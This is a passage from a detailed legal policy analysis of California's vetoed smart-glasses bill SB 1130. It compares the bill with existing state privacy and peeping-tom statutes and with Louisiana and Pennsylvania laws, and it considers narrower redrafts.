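TechNet and its allies accepted that people who make, sell or use disabling technology should be liable, but they objected to how the bill identified such technology. They argued that a retailer cannot reliably tell whether disabling an indicator is a product's main purpose or a secondary one, and that a manufacturer cannot know what a shop will emphasize in its advertising. They proposed liability only for someone who "knowingly manufactures, sells, or distributes a product for the specific purpose" of disabling indicators.

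The main-purpose test they criticized was a concession. Until May 22, the bill banned any technology that "enables" a person to disable an indicator, according to the Senate floor analysis. Read literally, that wording covered ordinary tools such as screwdrivers. The test excluded them by limiting the ban to products whose main purpose is disabling indicators. Federal copyright law has used a similar test since 1998, banning tools designed primarily to get around copy protection.

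The enrolled bill only partly met TechNet's request. It kept the test in all three forms but penalized only knowing violations, so a shop that sold a disabling product in good faith would have owed no penalty. TechNet deserves little credit for this, since the Senate committee's analysis shows that the word "knowingly" was already in the penalty clause in April.

The remaining difference concerns sellers who know how customers use a product but have another purpose in selling it. Suppose an online shop sells a small opaque cap as a lens protector, and its reviews show that nearly everyone buys it to hide the recording light. Under SB 1130, the shop could have been liable once it knew this, because the cap was likely to be used mainly to disable an indicator. Under TechNet's standard, the shop could have argued that its specific purpose was to sell lens protectors. The bill's version is better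 here, since almost any seller can put a harmless label on a product.

The knowledge requirement mostly addressed TechNet's worry as it applied to general retailers. Until someone tells it, an electronics store that stocks thousands of items does not know that one of them is mainly for hiding recording lights. It could then have removed the item at little cost.

### Gaps in the ban

The rule on selling technology did not clearly cover the $60 service, because someone who alters a customer's glasses for a fee is selling labor and might use only ordinary tools. If he worked in California, he would still have violated the bill by disabling the light himself. If the customer mailed the glasses to a workshop in Nevada, it is much less clear that anyone would have violated the bill, because the customer would not have disabled the light and the workshop would have done so outside the state.

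The bill would have been even harder to apply to secondhand glasses. A person who bought a pair that someone else had already modified would not have disabled anything, and the glasses are a recording device, not a tool for disabling one. The bill did not ban wearing them. From 2028 the seller could have been liable for selling a device without a working indicator, but before then neither the sale nor the use would clearly have been illegal. A rule against knowingly recording people with a device whose indicator had been disabled would have closed this gap and covered the person doing the recording, who worried the public most.

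The bill also did not say who could sue for the civil penalties. Its clause against private lawsuits covered only the Penal Code section, but California courts usually do not let private people enforce a law that does not clearly allow it, so enforcement would probably have fallen to the attorney general or local prosecutors. A $2,500 penalty is a strong deterrent to selling a $60 modification if someone enforces it, but an official would first have had to find the seller, who might have been advertising under a false name from another state.

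## Whether California law already forbids such recording

California already punishes much of the recording that SB 1130 would have banned. Existing law is strongest against recording private conversations and weakest against silently filming someone who is fully dressed. It does not require wearable devices to have recording indicators or prohibit people from disabling them.

The law Newsom cited on confidential communications is section 632 of the Penal Code. The other law he cited, on recording people in private places, is almost certainly section 647(j), the "peeping-tom" law, though Sataua and the Associated Press do not give a section number. People who learn they were recorded may also be able to sue under section 637.2 of the Penal Code, section 1708.8 of the Civil Code or the state constitution.

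### Private conversations

Section 632 applies to anyone, whether a participant or a stranger, who intentionally uses an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone taking part. According to Counsel Stack's *PEN Code § 632* (2026), the penalty is a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment for up to a year in county jail or for a term in state prison, or both.

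*Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), written by Justice Kennard for a unanimous state supreme court, set out the test for whether a conversation is confidential. As the First Amendment Coalition summarizes it, a conversation is confidential if one participant reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The content doesn't have to be secret, so a patient who plans to tell her family everything the doctor says is still protected while the doctor is talking. A conversation is not confidential if it takes place at a public gathering, or if the people talking may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them.

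Supporters of SB 1130 underrated section 632. Camera glasses are plainly an electronic recording device, and the section does not require the device to be visible, contrary to the labor federation's complaint about existing law. The chapter containing section 632 opens with a declaration, quoted by the Senate Public Safety Committee, that warns of "new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping.

A wearer can argue that a conversation was not confidential if the other person saw the glasses' light blinking and so should have expected a recording. As smart glasses become common, defendants may make the same argument about anyone who keeps talking to a person in thick frames. SB 1130 would have made this argument harder by requiring explicit consent, although the bill's own privacy test might have allowed a similar defense.

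Section 632 also bars courts from admitting an illegal recording as evidence, except to prove the illegal recording itself, according to LegalFina's *Section § 630*. SB 1130 had no such rule for its new offense. Section 632 prohibits making a recording but does not prohibit publishing it, as the First Amendment Coalition points out. California added a narrow rule on publication after people secretly recorded healthcare providers, a change that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)* dates to 2017. SB 1130 would not have banned publication either, even though the harassment that supporters described mostly began when someone posted a video.

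### Silent video

Smart glasses usually record sound along with video, but a wearer can film someone while nobody is speaking. California's appellate courts disagree about whether section 632 applies to a recording like that.

In *People v. Gibbons* (1989), the California Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had used a video camera hidden in his bedroom closet to film himself having sex with three women on separate occasions. None of them knew about the camera until the police found the tapes. According to a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court held that the law protects physical communication such as sexual intercourse, whether or not the camera records sound.

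Another panel took a narrower view eleven years later. Craig Drennan, a school superintendent in Modoc County, had a hidden camera installed in a high school principal's office. It periodically photographed the area around the desk, without sound. In *People v. Drennan* (Blease, 2000), the court reversed the superintendent's conviction because the photographs did not reveal the content of any conversation. The court said the legislature meant to prohibit recording what people communicate, "not the photographing of two or more people carrying on a conversation" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *soundless videotaping not recording under wiretap statute*, 2000).

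The results can be reconciled, though not all of the reasoning can. A film of two people having sex shows what they express to each other, while a photograph of a man at his desk shows no such exchange. On that reading, silent video of intimate contact may violate section 632, but silent video of a patient sitting on an examination table probably does not.

A manual for prosecutors, the Alameda County District Attorney's *Secretly Recording Conversations*, says the law is not limited to audio. A trial judge could agree, because California trial judges may choose between conflicting appellate decisions. But *Drennan* is the newer decision and the closer match for most silent video, so a prosecutor who relied on section 632 alone would take a considerable risk.

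### The peeping-tom law

Section 647(j) defines several crimes, and much of the debate over SB 1130 was about only one of them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1129* (2019) contains the full text.

Paragraph (3) prohibits secret filming. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant

- used a concealed camera to secretly film or photograph an identifiable person who may be fully or partly undressed,
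- did so without that person's consent or knowledge,
- did so in a bedroom, bathroom, changing room or other area where the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy,
- wanted to view the person's body or underwear, and
- intended to invade the person's privacy.

The statute applies even if the victim is dressed, and being the victim's employer, employee or landlord is no defense. A man who hides a camera in a fitting room to watch customers undress has committed the crime even if the only customer he films keeps her clothes on. But a prosecutor must prove that the defendant's purpose was to view the victim's body or underwear. Someone who films a clothed patient to make fun of her online may not have had that purpose.

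Paragraph (1) has fewer conditions, requiring neither a concealed camera nor an interest in anyone's body. It applies to a person who looks into a private area, or "otherwise views" its interior "by means of any instrumentality", with the intent to invade the privacy of someone inside. The listed instruments range from periscopes to mobile phones, and the 2019 amendment added electronic devices and drones. Camera glasses fall under two items on the list, cameras and electronic devices.

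This is probably the provision Newsom had in mind, since press accounts of his message mention recording in private places but not concealment or undress. The committee analyses of March 24 and July 1 quoted only paragraph (3), as did TechNet and its allies in their June letter. Legislators who relied on these documents would have compared SB 1130 with the narrower crime and overestimated how much the bill would add to existing law.

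Paragraph (1) still fits smart glasses poorly, because it prohibits viewing, while SB 1130 would have prohibited recording. Most smart glasses have no display, so a technician who films a client sees her with the naked eye, not through the device. A defense lawyer could add that the law is aimed at people who look into a room from outside it, whereas the client had let the technician in.

Neither argument is very strong. The words "otherwise views" are broad, the text does not require the viewer to be outside, and someone who watches the clip later is viewing the room by means of a camera. The *Drennan* court also suggested that prosecutors could have charged the superintendent under section 647(k), which then contained the rule on viewing by camera. This shows that the rule can apply to a camera inside the room, although the suggestion did not decide the case and the superintendent was not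 in the room with his camera.

Both paragraphs require intent to invade someone's privacy, which SB 1130 did not. A man who films his own workout in a locker room and carelessly includes someone changing behind him probably lacks that intent. Section 647(j)(1) also does not cover sound.

A first offense under section 647(j) carries California's general misdemeanor penalty of up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. For a repeat offense, or if the victim was a minor, the maximum is a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. SB 1130 would have allowed up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine for a first offense.

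### Whether a camera on someone's face is concealed

Consumer Reports noted in its April letter that a wearable device is "not generally hidden", which gives some reason to doubt that paragraph (3) covers smart glasses. Unlike a camera hidden behind a vent, smart glasses sit in plain view on the wearer's face, with a visible lens and a light that blinks during recording, so a defendant could argue that he concealed nothing.

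The best reply is that the law applies to concealed cameras, and a camera can be concealed inside a visible object. The reporter in the *Sanders* case wore hers in a hat, and it was concealed even though the hat was not. Smart glasses hide their cameras about as well, and few participants in the 2020 experiment with camera glasses found the camera easy to notice.

How well this reply works depends on how the recording was made. If the light was off or covered, or the wearer told the client that these were ordinary prescription glasses, a jury could easily find that he had concealed the camera. If the light was blinking in a well-lit room, it is much harder to prove that he concealed the camera or filmed "secretly". A client lying face down would not have seen the light, but the wearer could say that he had used the glasses as the manufacturer intended.

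Prosecutors in the United Kingdom have used an older offense in a serious case involving smart glasses. A man pleaded guilty to voyeurism after using the glasses to record sex with a woman without her consent, in what Workplace Privacy Report calls the country's first criminal prosecution involving them. A guilty plea under British law doesn't settle what "concealed" means in California.

Paragraph (1) of section 647(j) does not require concealment, so Consumer Reports' doubt is mistaken for that crime. The doubt is reasonable for the other crime in the section, but the letter cited the whole section without distinguishing between the two.

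### Suing over a recording

Section 637.2 gives people the strongest right to sue. It is the source of the $5,000 or triple damages that SB 1130 offered until August, and it also lets a court order the defendant to stop. It covers violations of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which includes section 632, so people can sue under it if someone records their private conversation. People who were only filmed usually cannot, because section 647(j) is not part of the act, but they could if a court followed *Gibbons* and treated the video as a recorded communication.

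Civil Code section 1708.8 offers only limited protection against video recording. According to the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, a person is liable for using any device, in a manner offensive to a reasonable person, to try to capture an image or sound recording of someone engaged in private, personal or family activity. A court can award up to three times the damages. But the rule applies only if the person would have had to trespass to get the image or recording without the device.

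That condition fits a photographer with a long lens outside a celebrity's garden, but not a waxing technician, who is in the room lawfully and can see everything the glasses film. It might apply to a shopper who holds his glasses over a fitting room partition, if he would have had to trespass in the next cubicle to get the same view in person.

California's constitutional right to privacy covers video and does not depend on a trespass, but a claim fails unless the invasion is serious. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides, Inc.*, the California Supreme Court ruled for an employer that had run a hidden office camera only after working hours and never recorded the employees who sued.

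Public employees also lost in *Sacramento County Deputy Sheriffs' Assn. v. County of Sacramento* (1996). The county had put a video camera in its jail's release office after inmates' money went missing 11 times in three months. The trial court found that the plaintiffs had no reasonable expectation of privacy there and ruled against them, including on their claims under section 632 and for intrusion. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment.

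A waxing client would have a far better case than any of these employees, because she would have been undressed in a closed room and the technician would have had no comparable reason to film. If the video was silent, however, she could not claim a fixed sum like the $5,000 under section 637.2. She would have to prove the amount of her damages, which may deter a lawyer from taking the case if nobody posted the video.

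SB 1130 would not have helped her with this, because the enrolled text on GovBuddy gave her no new right to sue.

### Three recordings under existing law and under the bill

The table compares three recordings that someone makes with smart glasses in California without asking. It assumes that the salon, the clinic and the office all count as places of business under SB 1130.

| Recording | Is it already a crime? | Can the person sue now? | Would SB 1130 have made it a crime? | What would the bill have added? |
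|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technician films a client during a Brazilian wax | Probably, under 647(j); also under 632 if the glasses record a private conversation | Yes, and for at least $5,000 if 632 applies | Yes | Some: no need to prove intent to invade privacy or a concealed camera |
| A nurse silently films a clothed patient in an examination room | Only if the nurse intended to invade the patient's privacy | Perhaps, if the invasion was serious | Yes | The most: a crime whatever the nurse's purpose |
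| A loan officer records a private talk with a customer in a closed office | Yes, under 632, possibly as a felony | Yes, for at least $5,000 | Yes | Almost nothing: a lower maximum penalty and no new right to sue |

In the salon, much depends on whether anyone speaks. Clients and technicians usually chat, and in a closed treatment room they can reasonably expect that nobody is recording them. Recording their conversation could therefore expose the technician to a heavier penalty than SB 1130 would have, even if the video did the client more harm. If neither spoke, the prosecutor would need section 647(j), and the technician might say that she was making a training video. A jury might not believe her, but her purpose would not have mattered under SB 1130.

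The nurse's criminal liability depends on his motive. If he films the patient to mock her on Instagram, a prosecutor can argue that he intended to invade her privacy and charge him under section 647(j)(1). If he wants to show a colleague how the room is arranged, he probably commits no crime under either section. SB 1130 would have treated the two videos alike. Medical confidentiality laws would limit what a nurse could do with the footage, but they do not apply to another patient wearing smart glasses.

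In the office case, if the door had been open, SB 1130 might have protected slightly more than existing law does. A conversation that coworkers can be expected to overhear is not confidential under section 632. But SB 1130 used the broader idea of privacy from *Sanders*, which does not depend on whether coworkers can hear, so a recording in a shared back office could have violated the bill without violating section 632.

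### How much of the recording ban was new

Newsom's objection holds for the recordings most people would think of first. Someone who uses glasses to spy on people undressing, or to record a private conversation, already risks prosecution in California. In some respects, existing law is also broader than SB 1130 would have been. It applies to phones and hidden cameras as well as wearable devices, it protects people at home, and section 647(j)(3) expressly includes photographs.

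If the objection is that existing law covers everything the bill would have banned, it is wrong. SB 1130 would mostly have added a ban on video of people in private areas where no confidential conversation takes place and a prosecutor cannot prove an intent to invade anyone's privacy. Many of the people who make such videos are careless rather than malicious, like the man filming his workout in the locker room. To that extent, the recording ban would have added most to existing law in the cases where Newsom's other complaint, that it could catch ordinary people, was strongest.

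Supporters reasonably answer that intent is hard to prove. A voyeur can also say that he was filming his workout, and a technician can say that she forgot the glasses were on. Under section 647(j), a prosecutor has to refute such excuses with circumstantial evidence, such as a disabled light, a folder of similar clips or a lie about what the glasses were. SB 1130 would have made the prosecutor's task much simpler by requiring proof only that the wearer had recorded someone there without explicit consent. Whether that justifies exposing the careless man to a year in jail is a question of fairness that the existence of section 647(j) does not settle.

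A separate rule would also have been easier to find. Section 647 is California's disorderly conduct law, which also covers matters such as begging, prostitution and public drunkenness. A salon owner who wants to know whether her staff may film clients is unlikely to look there, or to guess that "otherwise views, by means of any instrumentality" may include smart glasses. Reyes could fairly claim that SB 1130 would have made the law clearer to that owner, although the bill left several of its own terms undefined.

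The bill overlapped with older laws, but it expressly left prosecutors free to use section 632 instead. Without that provision, a loan officer's lawyer could have argued that SB 1130's misdemeanor was now the only charge available, because courts sometimes treat a newer, more specific crime as replacing a general one. A prosecutor with a doubtful case under section 632 could also have offered the misdemeanor in a plea bargain. The overlap would therefore have done little harm, though that is a weak reason to create a crime.

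### No existing rule on indicators

None of the laws on recording requires a device to have a light or a sound. Someone who pays $60 to have the light on his glasses disabled does not violate section 632 or section 647(j) unless he then records or spies on someone, and neither does the person who disables it. The civil laws likewise require an actual or attempted invasion of privacy. Reyes told the Assembly privacy committee that existing statutes did not adequately deal with disabled indicators, and she was clearly right on this point.

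Several other laws come closer to regulating recording with smart glasses. The Senate privacy committee's April analysis mentions SB 296, a 2023 law that requires buyers and passengers to be told about cameras that manufacturers install inside vehicles. That law does not cover glasses. The analysis also lists the California Consumer Privacy Act, which requires businesses to tell consumers what personal information they collect. The act may affect what Meta does with footage from its customers, but it does not require the wearer to warn anyone.

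The closest thing to a recording indicator in existing California law is in Section 633.1 of the Penal Code, which SB 1130 would have amended for other reasons. The section lets police at certain international airports record calls to their public phone lines if a series of electronic tones alerts the caller to the recording. The tones serve the same purpose as a recording light on smart glasses, but the section applies to only a handful of police departments.

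Section 635 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to make, sell or possess devices designed or intended primarily or exclusively for eavesdropping on other people's communications. Ordinary camera glasses have too many other uses to qualify. The section doesn't cover stickers that hide the glasses' light either, because a sticker doesn't pick up any communication. A prosecutor might try section 635 against someone who sells glasses with the light already disabled and advertises them for spying on conversations, but most of the trade in secret recording equipment would be unaffected, especially sales to buyers who want video.

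Existing law discourages tampering indirectly. If a man disables the recording light and then films someone in a changing room, the disabled light is good evidence that he concealed the camera and meant to invade the person's privacy. But this evidence is useful only after someone has discovered the recording, and the light is supposed to alert people while they can still object.

The objection that the bill duplicates existing law therefore does not apply to any of its rules on indicators. Even TechNet and its allies did not claim in their letter that existing law covered tools for disabling the indicators.

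The indicator requirement was also new, and it drew heavily on a proposal from Consumer Reports. In its April letter, the organization proposed banning the sale of wearable devices without "sufficiently prominent indicators", and the enrolled bill used almost the same words. Consumer Reports argued that Meta's light, whatever its faults, was "by no means assured going forward". California law still lets any manufacturer sell camera glasses with a dimmer light or none.

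## What a narrower law could look like

Other states also worked on this problem in 2026. Louisiana passed a law that applies only to glasses and only to conversations, and a Pennsylvania House committee approved rules for the devices themselves. In April the legal-information company LexisNexis counted at least 10 states with bills that mentioned "smart glasses" or "AI glasses". Most of these bills, including one that became law in Utah, aimed to ban the glasses in schools. SB 1130 used neither phrase, so the count may have missed other bills like it.

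A school ban is simple to write because nobody has to decide whether a student recorded anything or whether a classmate expected privacy. But it would not protect a client in a waxing salon, so Louisiana and Pennsylvania are better models for a redraft of SB 1130.

### Louisiana's notice rule

Louisiana's House Bill 410, by State Representative Laurie Schlegel, became Act 965 and took effect on August 1, 2026, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026). The enrolled text, *House Bill No. 410* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026), prohibits a participant in a "direct conversation" from intentionally using "a wearable eyeglass recording device" to film or transcribe it without specific notice to everyone taking part. A direct conversation is an in-person conversation addressed to particular individuals, where a reasonable person would not expect it to be filmed or transcribed.

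The act does not define an eyeglass recording device, but the term does not include a smartwatch on any ordinary reading. The act also does not clearly cover glasses that record only sound. It applies to someone who uses them to "video and record or transcribe" a conversation, so a wearer could argue that a sound recording without video or a transcript is legal.

Schlegel's original bill required everyone present to agree to a recording. She changed this to a duty to inform them when the House Civil Law Committee heard the bill in March, according to the Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026). Someone who objects to being recorded can therefore only stop talking or leave. A blinking light alone probably does not satisfy the act, because the phrase "specifically notified" suggests telling people.

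The Senate then narrowed the bill further by limiting it to glasses instead of a broader category of portable devices, adding exceptions for workplaces and vehicles, and requiring people who sue to prove actual damages, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *House Summary of Senate Amendments* (2026).

Act 965 covers the pick-up videos that SB 1130 would mostly have missed. A man who approaches a woman on a beach and films their conversation through his glasses has to tell her he is recording, because the act is not limited to private areas or places of business. A food influencer has to tell the waiter taking the order, but not the diners in the background, because the act exempts background recording in public places that is not directed at anyone in particular.

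In private places, the act is much weaker than SB 1130. It does not apply to someone who films a stranger undressing in silence, because there is no conversation. It also exempts anyone who records a conversation without taking part in it, or in their own home. The act therefore does not prohibit a man from filming a date in his apartment without telling her, although other laws may.

The workplace exception makes the waxing case uncertain. It covers "recordings or transcriptions" that a participant makes at their own place of work, while most of the other exceptions cover "videos and recordings or transcriptions". The difference suggests that a technician may record the audio of her conversation with a client but may not film it, though a defense lawyer could argue that a video is also a recording.

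The act has no fine or jail term. A person who breaks it owes damages, court costs and attorney fees, but only if the person suing shows actual damages from unlawful "videoing and recording and dissemination". Read literally, the act means that a woman who discovers a man's video of her before he posts it cannot recover anything. The legislature's digest has "or dissemination", which would let her sue earlier, but a court would start from the words of the act.

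Louisiana's exceptions for evidence are broader than California's. The act lets a participant record to preserve evidence for a civil case they anticipate, so a car buyer could secretly film a salesperson's promises. Even so, the Louisiana Press Association warned while the bill was pending that it could hinder journalism, according to LexisNexis. A reporter who films an interview through glasses has to disclose the recording unless an exception applies, such as the one for officials doing their jobs in public.

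If California copied Louisiana's rule, Newsom's objection about smartwatches would not apply. His objection about duplication would still apply to private conversations, because section 632 already requires everyone's consent to record them. But section 632 does not protect a conversation that the participants should expect others to overhear. Louisiana's test depends only on whether they should expect someone to film or transcribe it, so the same rule in California would add protection on beaches and in restaurants. It would also cover glasses that keep a transcript and delete the audio, which SB 1130 would not have covered.

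California would not have been the first state to restrict recording with smart glasses, because Louisiana's Act 965 had been in force for two months when Newsom vetoed SB 1130. The Associated Press reported that the bill would have been the first law of its kind. That is easier to defend if it refers to the bill's criminal penalties and required indicator, since Louisiana's act has neither.

### Pennsylvania's rules for devices

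Pennsylvania State Representative Joe Ciresi introduced House Bill 2603 in early June. He said it would require all smart glasses made, sold and used in the state to have a visual indicator showing when they record video or audio, according to the Pennsylvania House's *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. But BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* pointed out that the requirement also applied to "other wearable recording devices", so the bill was too broad in much the same way as SB 1130. In one respect it was harder on watchmakers, because it required a visible signal, while SB 1130 would have accepted a chime.

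The bill, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Smart Glasses Would Legally Require a Recording Light Under Proposed Law*, would have barred people from using a wearable recording device to capture another person "in any place" without that person's "actual knowledge" if the device's visual indicator was missing or disabled. SlashGear's *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* (2026) described this as a requirement to get permission, but the quoted text requires only that the other person know.

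This rule would have closed several gaps in SB 1130. Someone who secretly recorded people with smart glasses in Pennsylvania would have broken the law even if they had bought the glasses secondhand with a dead recording light, or mailed them to a workshop in another state to have the light disabled. A separate ban, which Moneywise quotes, applied to anyone who used technology or other means to "disable or obstruct" an indicator. "Obstruct" plainly covers putting a sticker over the light, while SB 1130 used only "disable".

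The rule would also have prohibited harmless behavior that SB 1130 did not. Suppose a man takes a call on the sidewalk using a watch with no recording light, and the microphone picks up a passerby who does not know it. On its face, the quoted text prohibits this because it applies everywhere, not only in private areas of businesses. Yet it allows him to film the same passerby through glasses with a working light, even if the passerby never notices.

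SB 1130 would have required retailers to give buyers a separate, conspicuous notice about recording laws. Such a notice is a cheap way to inform careless owners, the people the bill's recording ban was most likely to surprise. SlashGear reported that the bill made few exceptions, including one for police conducting a lawful criminal investigation, and called the penalties "quite hefty". However, Gizmodo found no stated penalty for disabling an indicator.

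The House Communications and Technology Committee, which Ciresi chairs, advanced a smart-glasses bill on October 7, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill was almost certainly an amended version of HB 2603. As Sataua describes it, the bill required visible indicators and barred devices from using biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the geometry of a face) to identify non-users.

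SB 1130 had no such rule. In the letter that the Assembly privacy committee quoted, Consumer Reports warned that facial recognition would let any wearer instantly identify a passerby and might link that person to details from social media. A recording light does not address this harm well, because glasses could match a face to a name without saving any video.

Newsom's objection that the bill duplicated existing law would not apply to a biometric rule, since the two laws he cited punish spying and recording, not identification. His objection that the bill was too broad would be weaker too, because the rule would restrict a particular function instead of every device that can record. Blind users who want their glasses to tell them which friend has walked in would be the most likely to lose from it. SB 1130's exemption for assistive technology could have served as a model for protecting that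 use.

Some states may already restrict identification of this kind. Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argued that facial recognition and voiceprint capture by AI glasses could violate biometric-privacy laws, according to LexisNexis. He pointed to a 2022 lawsuit in which customers alleged, under Illinois law, that a cosmetics company's virtual try-on tools had captured their facial geometry without proper consent. The company settled and denied wrongdoing, so the case did not establish how a court would treat glasses.

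The Pennsylvania bill probably won't pass this session. It was still pending on November 23, according to WPXI's *Thinking of buying smart glasses for the holidays?* (2026). WPSU's *Pa. House advances bills limiting student cellphone use and Flock-like cameras* (2026) reported that legislators had scheduled only two session days after the November election, and La Nación's *Lawmakers send Shapiro bill to close meeting notice loophole* described October 21 as the likely last day of formal voting. Bills that fail to pass must start over next year, according to The Express' *As Pennsylvania’s legislature wraps up its session, many bipartisan bills are poised* (2026).

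The table compares the Louisiana act and Ciresi's original bill with SB 1130.

| | Louisiana Act 965 | Pennsylvania HB 2603, as introduced | SB 1130, as enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | Eyeglass recording devices | Smart glasses and other wearable recording devices | Devices designed to be worn, not held, that can record or send sound or video |
| Main duties | Tell everyone in a conversation about filming or transcribing | Include a visual indicator; do not disable or obstruct it; do not secretly record without a working one | Get explicit consent in private areas of businesses; include a prominent indicator from 2028; do not disable it |
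| Who bears them | Wearers taking part in the conversation | Manufacturers, retailers and wearers | Manufacturers, retailers and wearers |
| Main exceptions | Public meetings, police, evidence, the wearer's home and, in part, workplace and vehicle | Police in lawful criminal investigations | Police cameras, employers' headsets, ordinary headphones, assistive technology |
| Penalty | Damages, court costs and attorney fees | Penalties that SlashGear called "quite hefty" | Up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine; civil penalties of up to $2,500 for sales violations |
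| Does it cover a smartwatch? | No | Probably, if the watch can record | Yes, if the watch can save recordings or carry calls |

### Limiting the bill to glasses or cameras

A California legislator could try to address Newsom's objections by limiting SB 1130 to glasses or cameras, keeping only its ban on disabling indicators, or amending the peeping-tom law. Senate committee staff suggested a version of the peeping-tom amendment in March. The other two options are hypothetical, based on the objections to the bill and on what other states have tried.

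Adding a few words to limit the definition to eyewear, as Louisiana did, would remove every smartwatch from the bill. It would also leave out AI pendants and camera-equipped earbuds, and give manufacturers a reason to move the camera from the frame to a necklace or lapel pin. The bill would still cover some glasses without cameras, such as a pair that amplifies a companion's voice and carries phone calls.

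A definition based on cameras would fit the problem better. It could cover any device that has a camera and is "designed to be worn on the body, rather than held". This would exclude most smartwatches, as well as hearing aids, waiters' earpieces, ordinary headphones and lecturers' collar microphones. The legislature would no longer need separate exclusions for most of these products, and the sales rule would no longer accidentally put hearing aid sales at risk. A child's watch with a camera would still need an indicator, but the child's classmates have the same reason to want one as people near camera glasses.

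This redraft would no longer cover devices that record only sound. That would matter little for the recording ban, because section 632 already protects private conversations from recording on any device. It would matter more for the indicator rule, because an AI pendant could record all day without alerting the people around it.

If the legislature changed only the device definition, camera glasses would still have to signal during some phone calls, because the bill's definition of capture included sound. The legislature could limit that definition to images and explicitly include photographs, which the enrolled bill may have left out by accident. The required signal would then match what Meta's light already does for saved photos and videos, though the light would still have to be bright enough.

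Limiting the recording ban to images would also partly answer the objection that the bill duplicates existing law, because the ban would apply mainly where that law is weakest. It would still overlap somewhat with the peeping-tom law, especially when someone films another person undressing.

### Keeping only the ban on disabling indicators

A bill that only banned disabling recording indicators would be the easiest to pass. No existing California law prohibits this tampering, so the objection that the bill duplicates existing law would no longer apply. TechNet and its allies accepted the aim of such a ban, so any remaining dispute over the "primary purpose" test would be about how to word the law.

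The smartwatch objection would still apply unless the legislature also changed the device definition or required proof of a purpose, because an owner who silenced her watch's chime could still break the law. A ban on disabling an indicator "in order to conceal recording from others" would protect her. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, but someone who pays $60 to have a recording light drilled out will have trouble giving an innocent explanation.

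The legislature could add Pennsylvania's rule against secretly recording with a disabled device and limit it to cameras. That would cover people who buy modified glasses, whom SB 1130 might have missed.

Even with these improvements, the redraft would give up most of what Reyes wanted, because tampering seems rare and many bystanders probably overlook a working indicator light. A company could also avoid the ban by selling glasses without one.

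A better compromise would keep the sales rule too and drop only the recording ban, the part of SB 1130 that duplicated existing law. Combined with a definition based on cameras, it would meet both objections the press reported from Newsom's message. A client filmed in a treatment room would then depend on existing law, but she would have a better chance of noticing the recording.

### Amending the peeping-tom law

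In March, the Senate Public Safety Committee staff asked whether the legislature should put the bill's language into section 647(j), which they thought "more closely resembles the intent" of the recording ban. Reyes kept the ban in the chapter on eavesdropping. Moving it unchanged would not have met Newsom's objections, because the ban would have kept its broad device definition and section 647(j) would have contained two overlapping offenses.

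A smaller amendment could revise the existing offenses. The legislature could specify in the paragraph on secret filming that a "concealed" camera includes one built into glasses or another worn item that people may not recognize as a camera. That would settle the doubt Consumer Reports raised. The legislature could also add recording to the paragraph on viewing private areas, so that a technician could not argue that she saw the client with her own eyes rather than through the glasses.

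The legislature made a similar change in 2019, when it added electronic devices and drones to the viewing paragraph. Newsom could hardly have called such an amendment a duplicate, because it would clarify existing offenses without creating a new one. It would not affect a watch that records only sound, and the requirement of intent to invade someone's privacy would protect owners who record by accident.

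The amendment would protect people in some places that SB 1130 left out. Section 647(j) applies in homes and warehouse changing rooms as well as in salons and gyms. But the usual maximum for a first offense would be six months in jail instead of a year.

The amendment's main drawback is that it would not cover cases in which a prosecutor cannot prove intent, such as careless filming in a locker room. Reyes wanted such cases to be decided by whether the person filmed had consented, whatever the wearer's purpose. The amendment would also not address recording lights, so the legislature would need a second bill if it wanted bystanders to have a warning.

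None of these redrafts would prohibit most of the pick-up videos that men film on beaches and outside bars. A rule like Louisiana's would help more with those videos than any narrower version of SB 1130, but it would raise harder questions about journalism and free speech. California could keep the duty to give notice and drop the requirement to prove that someone spread the video, so that a woman who found out about a video early could ask a court to stop its publication.

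### Prospects for a new California bill

The new legislative session opens on December 7, and Reyes's office did not tell Fortune in October whether she plans another bill. If she does not introduce one, supporters such as Consumer Reports could look for another legislator who will.

A new bill would have to go through every committee again, and the votes for SB 1130 would not carry over. But its sponsors would start with a text that both houses approved by wide margins, and the August amendments already settled several disputes with employers and manufacturers. They could also quote Newsom's statement that invasive uses of the technology require legislation, though his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign the bill.

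California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. A bill passed in 2027 could therefore take effect in January 2028, when SB 1130's indicator requirement would have begun. Manufacturers would probably ask for more time to redesign their products, but a ban on tampering or an amendment to section 647(j) would not require any redesign.
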